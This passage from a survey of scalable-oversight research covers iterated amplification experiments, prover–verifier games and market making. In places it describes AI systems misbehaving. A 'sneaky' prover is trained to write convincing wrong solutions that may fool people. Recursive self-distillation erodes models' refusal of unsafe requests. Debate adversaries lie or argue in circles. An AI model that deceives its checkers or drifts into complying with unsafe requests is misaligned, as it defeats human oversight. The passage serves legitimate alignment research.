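In the 2018 experiments, the whole loop worked, and errors did not grow out of control. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers.

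The test was also very easy. H was a program that always split the question correctly, and the training questions already covered every subquestion H would need, which the designer would have to arrange in a realistic setting. Wrong answers were the only bad behaviour the tasks allowed. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can be stable while its target keeps changing, but it provides little evidence about either assumption in messier settings.

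### People who see one step each

The research organisation Ought studied the first assumption in its work on "factored cognition", the idea that a group can do complex thinking when each member sees only a small piece of it. In its best-documented experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to judge claims about film reviews they had not read.

An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims each backed by its own quotations. A second expert added quotations to rebut each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if all its steps passed.

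Judges who saw only the claim performed at chance, but they did better when they also saw the arguments. At the most favourable settings, the larger arguments got 10 of 24 true claims accepted and only one of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data. Under them, a step passed if every judge gave it at least about 23%. A more natural rule, which passed a step when three-quarters of its judges gave it at least 50%, did much worse, and 40% of the claims it accepted were false.

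People disagreed widely about individual steps, even though each argument had only one to five. This is a problem because an argument passes only if every step does. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, an argument with five sound steps passes only 59% of the time.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and the review mentioned that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. A judge with the whole review would have seen immediately that the claim was false.

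This experiment tested decomposition alone, with no model and no training. It covered only half of decomposition, because experts had already built the arguments. It was also exploratory, and rebuttals could contain only quotations. In one setting, 12 true claims failed, and mistakes by the experts contributed to 8 of those failures. Ought expected larger arguments and better instructions to help. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence on whether people can judge a step without seeing the rest, which doubly-efficient debate also requires.

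### Arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, tested the same idea on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In the first task, GPT-3 evaluated nested arithmetic expressions, either directly or by writing out each intermediate result. In the second, it evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions, so each extra level multiplied the number of values to work out. For this task, some calls to GPT-3 listed the values needed and others combined them.

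| Levels | Nested, in one go | Nested, step by step | Branching, in one go | Branching, split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Splitting the problems into steps helped at every level, but accuracy still collapsed as the problems grew, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The intermediate results themselves mattered, since padding the prompts that asked for the answer in one step with blanks, to allow the same amount of computation, did not help.

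GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% on MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer choices, with or without worked solutions as examples. Random guessing would score 20%. The hard part of these problems was working out which steps to take, and the examples left much of that unstated.

Models now do such arithmetic easily, so the percentages are of historical interest. Like the earlier tests, these tested decomposition alone. The branching task is closer to amplification because it used separate model calls for separate jobs. In the nested task, the model wrote out its working in a single call, which is now called chain-of-thought reasoning.

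### Summarising a novel nobody has read

OpenAI's work on book summarisation is the closest anyone has come to running the amplification loop on a realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe their method as an instance of iterated amplification.

A program cut each book into passages. GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At every level, people wrote example summaries or chose between two summaries by the model, and the team trained the model on both. Someone judging a high-level summary read only the summaries it was made from. Having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

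The team then hired people to read 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen, and rate the summaries out of seven. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, and human summaries sometimes received the same scores. On average, the model's summaries still scored far below human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

Ratings for whole books were lower than those for any individual step because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. One mistake came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks for a character's hand, which the chapter makes clear is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and called it a marriage proposal. A person checking the next level up would have seen a marriage proposal in the text they were given and had no reason to object to one in the summary. Other information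 may be lost altogether, such as a growing resentment that shows only in details too minor for any chapter summary.

Training the upper levels was difficult too. A model trained only to summarize the first dozen or so passages and combine those summaries into one did about as well on whole books as a model trained at every level. The last of the fully trained models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was that every update to the model changed the summaries the higher levels worked from. More training on the lowest level did generally improve the summaries one level up, which is how amplification is supposed to work.

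This experiment tested more than decomposition, because the model learned from people who relied on its earlier work. But it did not test the whole amplification loop, because a fixed program did the splitting and nobody trained a model to summarise a book in one go. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a whole book.

### Debugging the split

Ought later moved from groups of people to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) wrote programs that answered questions about scientific papers through many small calls to a model. When an answer was wrong, they found the call responsible and split its task further or rewrote its instructions.

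Accuracy on new papers rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for reporting how well participants stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research. The placebo figures come from only 20 trials.

The team wrote a program to decide whether a trial had used a placebo. It followed their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, describing each one, and checking whether any received a placebo. They combined this with a cruder method that applied the question to each paragraph and pooled the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, and almost all of the improvement came from the cruder method. A simple search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%.

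More splitting could also hurt accuracy. Adding a step to discard redundant paragraphs reduced it from 61% to 54% on treatment adherence. Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long documents, which the models of the time handled badly.

The experiments tested only decomposition, without training a model on the final program's answers. Human developers designed every split and used the correct answers to find where it failed. Iterated amplification is meant for questions whose correct answers aren't known, so developers could not find the faulty step this way.

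### Models that call themselves

Current models can split questions themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text outside the model and let the model write code to search it, cut it up and call other models on the pieces. They limited how deep the calls could go. At depth 0 the model could use code but could not call other models. At depth 1 it could call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it called could also call others. GPT-5 did the top-level work and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls.

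| Task | Tokens of text | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

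On the documents, most of the gain came from searching text too long for GPT-5's 272,000-token context window, and recursion added only a few points. The last row is better evidence for decomposition. Its text fits easily in the window, but the task requires comparing nearly every entry with every other, and each extra level of calls helped. The task had only 20 questions, so the exact scores may not mean much.

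Helpers sometimes made performance worse. When Zhang and colleagues added a level of calls to an open model, Qwen3-Coder, its score on the code questions fell from 66 to 56.

They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of the much larger Qwen3-Coder working this way, which improved its results by a median of 28%. This is a form of distillation, but the small model learns to split problems well, whereas X in iterated amplification learns to answer without splitting them. So this too is mainly a test of decomposition, with no human supervision.

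*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter arrangement, in which each call sees only the text of its own subproblem and returns only an answer. That kind of isolation misled Ought's judges and the book summariser. But a model that chooses its own splits, unlike a fixed program, can at least include the context a helper will need. Decomposition by machines has improved a great deal since 2021, but these experiments measured accuracy against known answers. They did not test whether decomposition lets a person supervise work they could not otherwise check.

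### Do good habits survive repeated copying?

Two studies from 2026 bear on the second assumption, and at first sight they disagree.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained models on their own answers. At each stage, the model learned to respond as if it had been shown a short extra remark, and the updated model became the teacher for the next stage. The original models gave safe answers to every training question. The remarks were harmless, and showing them to the original models did not make them more willing to help with dangerous requests.

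After repeated rounds, however, Qwen3 14B went from complying with 31% of a standard set of 440 unsafe requests to as much as 97%. None of these requests had been used in training. Phi-4, from a different model family, went from 26% to 94%. When the remarks came from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals, Qwen3's compliance still reached 64%. The effect grew with size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Performance on mathematics and instruction following held up, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the change.

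These are worst cases because, for each run, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from the stage at which compliance was highest on a separate set of questions, leaving out models that had begun to produce nonsense. The effect did not appear with randomly chosen harmless questions or when the remark explicitly told the model to refuse. They tentatively suggest that each remark slightly shifts the first few words of an answer, where refusals begin, and that repetition compounds the shift.

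In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much less drift. ("Idempotent" means that repeating the operation changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on text written by the previous one.

The traits usually persisted or faded. In 270 trials with generated documents, a trait became substantially stronger in only 12. Strengthening was also hard to reproduce in ordinary fine-tuning. In one case, it did not recur in any of ten repeat runs from the same starting model with different random seeds. It also tended to ruin the model's writing, and one superstitious model ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

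The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another. Roe and colleagues trained each generation to prefer its predecessor's responses to those of the original model. Traits reliably grew stronger and the text stayed fairly coherent when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights, but the growth mostly disappeared when each started again from the original weights.

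That exception probably explains much of the apparent conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also carried the weights forward, and applied a small push in the same direction every time. Most of Roe's experiments reset the model and passed on only text, so small changes had less chance to build up. One study also measured the loss of a model's existing safety training, while the other measured the growth of a trait the researchers had added. Both used fairly small models and little training data, and nobody has yet run the two methods side by side.

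Christiano and colleagues ran iterated amplification with the weights carried forward, which is the more worrying setup in this comparison. But neither study includes the amplification step, in which a person splits questions and combines answers between rounds, and a team of copies produces better answers than the model could alone. In the full loop, a person who refused dangerous requests would keep putting refusals back into the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds a safeguard in which the person and the current model together inspect the model in training whenever its target changes. A few test questions would have exposed a jump from 31% to 97%. A slower or subtler drift might go unnoticed, especially once H′ has replaced the person and is learning from X's changing answers.

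### Abandoned or absorbed?

The online question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* describes Ought as largely inactive after its attempts at factored cognition failed, and reports that this made many people pessimistic. The person asking doubts that Ought's failure means the idea failed. Ought emphasised subproblems that someone could finish quickly, but iterated amplification does not require that, and a person could spend a week on each one.

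That objection seems right but limited. Ought's published experiment was too small to rule out factored cognition, let alone the amplification loop, which it never ran. There is better evidence against the stronger hope. When people or models saw only a small piece of a problem, they repeatedly lacked context that nobody had thought to give them, and combining the pieces made the errors worse. More time per piece would help only if each piece came with more of the surrounding material.

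The other reading is that the idea succeeded under different names. A reasoning model is more capable when it works through a problem at length than when it answers immediately, and training on the results makes the next model better at a first attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests that spending far more computation on this kind of thinking during training could lead to recursive self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification.

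At least one company, Deep Cogito, says it trained its language models with what it calls iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes this as a promising alignment technique. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big, releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the second version generates chains of reasoning during training and then learns from them. Here, longer reasoning replaces a person dividing up the question.

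These methods do share the loop's structure, but the structure was not new in 2018. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their method closely resembled AlphaZero, in which a search through possible moves improves on the network's first guess and the network learns to imitate the search. AlphaZero could also use the result of each game as a measure of success. Christiano and colleagues claimed as their own contribution a method that needed no such outside measure, because its goal came entirely from how a person split questions and weighed the answers.

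Much of today's training on reasoning still relies on an external check of whether the answer is correct. Reppert and colleagues describe an early example from 2022, in which Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning and then trained it on the attempts that reached the correct answer. Ground-truth training, which works on the same principle, is a good way to improve a model at mathematics and programming, but it doesn't help with the tasks iterated amplification was meant for, where answers can't be checked.

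The part of iterated amplification that has been adopted is the part that makes models more capable. People now have little role in deciding what counts as a good answer, and that role was the reason to expect the result to be safe. Reppert and colleagues warned in 2023 that training on outcomes would eventually overtake methods that supervise each step, unless someone built the tools to keep those methods competitive.

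The original proposal is easier to test now than it was in 2018. Researchers could have people split open-ended questions into easier ones for a current model to answer, then train the model on the combined answers. They could repeat this for several rounds, checking after each whether the model had become more accurate and whether it still refused the requests it refused at the start. Running the same process without people would show how much difference they make.

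## Do prover–verifier games make answers easier to check?

Iterated amplification relies on people to build a hard answer out of easier ones. In a prover–verifier game, a stronger model finds the answer by itself, and training pushes it to explain that answer in a way a weaker model can check. Researchers hope people will find these explanations easier to check too.

The idea behind prover–verifier games comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s. A powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier has no reason to trust the prover. Suppose the claim is that two networks of dots and lines are different, not the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier can check this without comparing the networks itself. It secretly picks one at random, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks the prover which one it redrew.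 If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, define the two properties of a valid proof system using error rates ε<sub>c</sub> and ε<sub>s</sub>, which must add up to less than 1:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts it from the honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub>.
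- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>s</sub>, whatever any prover does.

For ten rounds of the network test, ε<sub>c</sub> is 0 and ε<sub>s</sub> is 1/1,024.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

In an interactive proof, a mathematician designs the verifier's questions. Anil and colleagues wanted two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, to discover a method of proof through training instead. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". The two losses are therefore the same when the correct answer is yes, but lowering one raises the other when it is no.

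A small example from Anil and colleagues shows why the order of commitment matters. The verifier has to classify a hidden bit as 0 or 1 using only the prover's message. The prover can send the true bit or a blank, but not a false bit.

If the prover commits first, it reveals nothing. If it always sent the bit, the verifier would learn to answer "no" with certainty whenever the bit is 0, which would give the prover an infinite loss. If it always sends a blank, the verifier can do no better than 50:50, and the prover's loss is only −log<sub>2</sub> 0.5, or 1. If the verifier instead commits first, to saying "yes" only when it receives a 1, the prover can't win when the bit is 0 and must send the 1 to win when the bit is 1.

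The verifier must also commit to a rule before it receives the problem. Otherwise it could adopt the rule "always answer yes" for a problem whose answer is yes, and would never learn to check anything.

In practice, the two networks took turns making small adjustments, so neither was really fixed before the other. Anil and colleagues therefore tested each finished verifier by freezing it and either giving the prover much more training or searching directly for the most persuasive message. They ran these tests on the hidden-bit game, with 16 possible messages, and on the task of finding a coloured plus sign in a 10-by-10 image when the verifier could see only part of it.

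The verifiers accepted every true claim in both tasks and rejected every false one, except that direct search fooled the image verifier about 1% of the time. Verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every claim, true or false. (The results tables label the share of false claims rejected "precision", but the captions also call it specificity. Only specificity fits the cooperative verifiers' score of zero, because a verifier that accepts true claims can't have zero precision.) The tasks were tiny, and the image results came from the best of four runs, but the results support the prediction that a verifier needs an opponent to become reliable.

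### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game with language models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The verifier scores written solutions, and a single prover model is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles the prover is rewarded most for convincing solutions, but these must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

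Completeness now means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each solution a score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives 0 to every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the verifier-first game has both properties if provers can be any function from problems to solutions.

A problem from Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, can show how the training works. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did it lend in total? The answer is 168, but it is easy to stop at 126. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and the verifier gives them these invented scores, which average 0.5. (In training, scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.)

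| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 3 = 126, and 42 + 126 = 168 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| A rambling solution that reaches 168 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 42 × 3 = 126, so the answer is 126 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A rambling solution that reaches 210 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write solutions like the first, and the sneaky prover learns to write ones like the third. In the next round, the verifier trains on both kinds and should learn to detect the missing addition. The sneaky prover then has to make a subtler mistake.

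The prover and verifier both start each round from their original weights, but the verifier's training data carries over. That data is a mixture of right and wrong solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.

This reward breaks the theorem's assumption that a helpful prover always earns more for a right answer than for a wrong one. In the table, the helpful prover loses 1 for a rambling solution that reaches the right answer, 168, but only 0.5 for a clear solution that reaches the wrong answer, 126. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that satisfied the assumption, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which prover had written a solution without checking the mathematics.

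### Stronger verifiers, within limits

With the reward in the table, the verifier became harder to fool, as the theory predicted. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers solely to deceive it, with three different rewards. These provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. Two of the attacks could still fool verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round 4. The attacks went beyond those the verifier had trained against, though no set of attacks can cover every possible prover.

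The method worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers wrote nonsense. When it had as much as the prover, it did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these failures. They also suspect that a very weak verifier can't check anything, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If they are right, the method may need a chain of intermediate verifiers once models are far more capable than people.

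### Forty-five seconds to find the mistake

The human tests began with a model trained only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged this model's solutions more slowly and less accurately as its training went on.

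By contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after later rounds, until they were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned partly from human-written mathematics. The training used no human judgements of legibility, so writing for a small model had made the solutions clearer to people. This is the best result for prover–verifier games so far, and it surprised Kirchner and colleagues.

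But the main test showed people only the helpful prover's solutions, right and wrong. The wrong ones were not designed to mislead, so the test measured whether people could catch mistakes, not deception. The evidence on deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute for each solution and judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have tired or learned during that time.

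If the decline is real, the same training made the sneaky prover worse at fooling the verifier and better at fooling people. That would make sense, because the verifier was trained on the sneaky solutions and the people weren't. It would also mean that a verifier's soundness doesn't carry over to the people it stands in for. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill might also work on people.

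The training also depends on an answer key. The verifier learns from it, and it helps determine the prover's reward in both roles. By contrast, the debate training that Google DeepMind published in August 2026 used only the judge's votes to reward the model that gave the answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on other problems, but they did not test this.

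### The legibility tax

Training the prover to write answers that are easier to check also made it less accurate. According to Kim and Lee's summary, it solved roughly 60% of the problems, while the model trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

The theorem does not predict the loss of accuracy because it assumes provers of unlimited ability, so the helpful prover solves every problem at equilibrium. A real model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same piece of text. It also had to learn the sneaky role with the same weights, which may be why its accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

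The true loss of accuracy may be smaller. Accuracy improved over successive rounds, and Kirchner and colleagues point out that a model could reason freely first and then write a clear explanation. They also acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance outside these games. Requiring a checkable program instead of a bare answer cut the number of tasks solved from 93 to 68 out of 120. More computing time could make up some of the difference. With about five model calls per task, the best program-writing method matched what direct answers achieved with 1.4.

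*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how often weaker models could finish a problem when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write slightly less useful reasoning by this measure (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also among the most accurate, so a capable model can still be easy to follow.

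### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver only to be correct and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution to make it easier to check. In the faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it saw the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. A verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, as before.

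They prove that the verifier-first game is at equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translator's solution whenever that answer is right, and the verifier rejects every possible wrong solution. Unlike the theorem of Kirchner and colleagues, this one doesn't require the solver to be right every time.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
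|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The solver and the translator differ in accuracy by about one problem, so the loss of accuracy has essentially disappeared. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and told to end with it. It could match the solver's accuracy by copying a number. The method is meant to make answers easier to check, but Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations were. They also don't report how often the verifier caught the solver's mistakes, although the solver was wrong 43% of the time.

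Kim and Lee do publish translations of the library problem. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version has 42 books lent yesterday, 42 × 3 = 126 lent today, and a final answer of 168. It leaves out the step that adds the two numbers, which the untrained translator had included. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Every calculation in both versions is correct, so a reader can't tell which answer is right by checking the calculations. Kim and Lee count the faithful translator's shorter version as an improvement. This is only one example, but training seems to have removed the step a checker most needed.

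The ordinary game's score of 22.3% probably exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee say their version of the ordinary game may have done badly because the prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator could start from a finished solution. They also used small, old models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. Current models solve nearly all problems of this kind. A better experiment would use harder problems, let the ordinary prover reason privately, and have people check the results of both methods.

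### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, which corresponds to NP in complexity theory. If the verifier can ask questions, as in the network test, a single prover can in theory convince it of anything in PSPACE, which is as much as debate can achieve.

Hammond and Adam-Day studied games in which the verifier can ask questions. They also found that in the 2021 theory, equilibria are guaranteed to match valid proofs only if the players' strategies are restricted. Their version restores the match by scoring players on the worst case instead of the average. A verifier that is right on 99% of problems but always fails on one of them has a low average error but a worst-case error of 100%.

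Hammond and Adam-Day first trained small networks to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same. The verifier that could question one prover became nearly perfect. It could pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other, which is impossible in the one-message game. Debate and a version with two provers didn't help, although both are in theory at least as powerful. Hammond and Adam-Day think the simple questioning strategy was harder to learn with more than one prover.

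Hammond and Adam-Day then had GPT-4o try to convince GPT-4o-mini that programs were correct. Half of the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of seven characters. After eight rounds of training, every protocol beat a verifier trained alone. The protocols in which the verifier questioned one or two provers helped most, raising accuracy by about 11%. But the lone verifier rejected too many programs, and it became much more accurate when they changed the training to correct this, so some of the original gain was due to a weak baseline.

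Theorists have continued to extend the single-prover approach. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the fact that a developer controls the AI system acting as prover and can return it to an earlier point in the conversation to ask something else. Cross-examination in the 2020 physics debates used a similar trick.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) prompted models to act as a prover and a verifier that questions it. The prover supports its answer with three to five claims, and the verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 77% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers without revision. Those answers were right 84.2% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than the rest. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the difference disappeared or reversed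 for weaker pairs of models. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the subject knowledge to judge the answers.

The provers in those tests were trying to give correct answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also tested provers that had to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. Neither study trained the prover to win, so they don't show what a prover would learn from thousands of attempts.

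When people do the questioning, their mistakes create a further problem. Suppose a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each check, and a true claim has a 95% chance because the person sometimes makes a mistake. If a claim must pass five checks, the person accepts 3% of false claims and 77% of true ones. With ten checks, they accept only 0.1% of false claims, but just 60% of true ones. Adding checks improves soundness but reduces completeness, unless each check is easy enough for a person to do almost without error.

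## Has market making been tested?

Market making, which Hubinger proposed in 2020, trains a predictor of a person's final beliefs against an adversary that supplies the arguments. The 2023 survey *Large Language Model Alignment* treats the method as a variant of debate in which the person no longer has to pick a winner.

Hubinger noticed that market making resembles an older idea of Katja Grace's. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace asks how to hire an expert who can't fake evidence but may show you only the evidence that suits them. You can't pay extra for the truth, because you don't know what it is. Grace proposes paying the expert every time you change your mind. An expert who leaves you with the wrong conclusion then gives up money, because showing you the remaining evidence would change your mind again.

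### One question, three arguments

Suppose the question is whether the artist who signed a painting painted it. At each step, the predictor forecasts the probability that the person will end up assigning to "yes". The adversary then looks for the argument that will move that forecast the most.

| What the adversary has just shown | Forecast | Adversary's reward | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
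| Nothing yet | 0.70 | – | 0.53 |
| One pigment went on sale after the artist died | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.86 |
| A restorer used that pigment in a later repair | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The signature is slightly crooked | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |

The forecast has stopped moving, so the person reads all three arguments and gives a final probability of 0.80. If p\* is that final probability and p is a forecast, the predictor's loss is −p\* log p − (1 − p\*) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals p\*. The adversary's reward for each argument is how far that argument moved the forecast.

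The 0.10 forecast was the worst, so training mostly corrects the predictor's overreaction to the pigment. Once the predictor accounts for a possible restoration, the pigment argument barely changes its forecast, and the adversary gets little reward for raising it. After enough questions, the predictor's first forecast should be close to the person's final view, and the developers no longer need the adversary.

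Hubinger explains the equilibrium with a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. If "yes" costs $0.70 and "no" costs $0.30, a trader who can cut the real chance of "yes" to 10% gets back an average of $3 for each dollar spent on "no". The further the trader can push the chances from the price, the bigger the profit. So if the price stays still while such traders are free to act, it presumably already reflects everything they could do. In market making, the event is the person's answer and the traders' actions are the arguments, so the forecast settles where no further argument would move it.

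### What it was supposed to add to debate

Christiano had pointed out that rewarding changes of mind would let Grace's expert break the evidence into tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger's solution is to require a myopic adversary, one that maximizes only its reward for the current step. Such an adversary would reveal at once everything that pushes in its chosen direction.

Debate also needs myopia, but a looser kind, because a debater has to plan within a debate while ignoring all later ones. Hubinger thinks market making's stricter condition may be easier to enforce, because an inspector would only have to detect whether a model is planning several steps ahead, without working out where the planning stops. Hubinger considers this market making's most important advantage, but it depends on tools for looking inside models, and these may not be good enough. Market making would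 also require developers to keep two different models safe, while debate has only one.

Another claimed advantage of market making over debate applies to questions with many possible answers. A debate covers the two most convincing positions, while market making continues until no position would change the person's mind. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger said this probably made market making's equilibrium better than debate's, but he did not "believe that very strongly".

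Cross-examination could discourage lying in either method. If the pigment story were false, the adversary could question a saved copy of itself at the next step, expose the lie and earn another 0.60 for moving the forecast back to 0.70. The predictor should eventually learn that lies get exposed, and stop reacting to them.

### Adding up a list

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, liked the simplicity of the idea but doubted that it could match debate. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can add only two at a time. In a debate, the two sides can keep halving the list, as Alice and Bob did when counting primes, and reach a single number in ten steps. A market-making adversary can't use this shortcut because the person has no reason to believe its totals for the halves, so it would have to show about a thousand additions.

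Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own forecasts. If the list is 3, 5, 2 and 7, the adversary reports that the predictor gives 8 for the first half and 9 for the second, and the person checks only that 8 + 9 = 17. A predictor that is right about every shorter list can then settle only on the right total for this one. The same reasoning extends from lists of one number to lists of any length. Hubinger amended the proposal so that the adversary could query the predictor about anything.

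This makes the person rely on forecasts they can't check. In Shah's example of how this could go wrong, the adversary defends "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends that answer by citing 8 − 5 = 2. A person would catch this circular argument with small numbers but might miss it in long equations. Hubinger answered that the person could in principle insist that each claim rest on simpler ones. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice, because most questions outside arithmetic have no obvious simpler version. Another commenter added that a predictor that is usually right will still probably make a mistake somewhere in a long chain of claims, so training may not reward the correct answer. Hubinger and Shah both said they would like to see experiments.

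Hubinger turned the argument about sums into a more general proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (July 2020). With perfectly trained models, market making can solve at least every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. In the same post, Hubinger credited debate and several forms of amplification with solving only the problems in PSPACE, a class most theorists believe is smaller. Six days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger used nearly the same strategy to show that one of those forms of amplification also reaches EXP. HCH is an idealised tree of people who pass parts of a question to one another. Shah wrote in the newsletter that such proofs are worth having but don't apply directly to real models, which never reach the optimum.

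### Does the forecast settle on the truth?

Shah's other objection is about the equilibrium. Suppose 700 of 1,000 coins show heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the person has time to look at only ten. The person estimates the total number of heads by counting the heads among those ten and assuming that half of the other 990 are heads.

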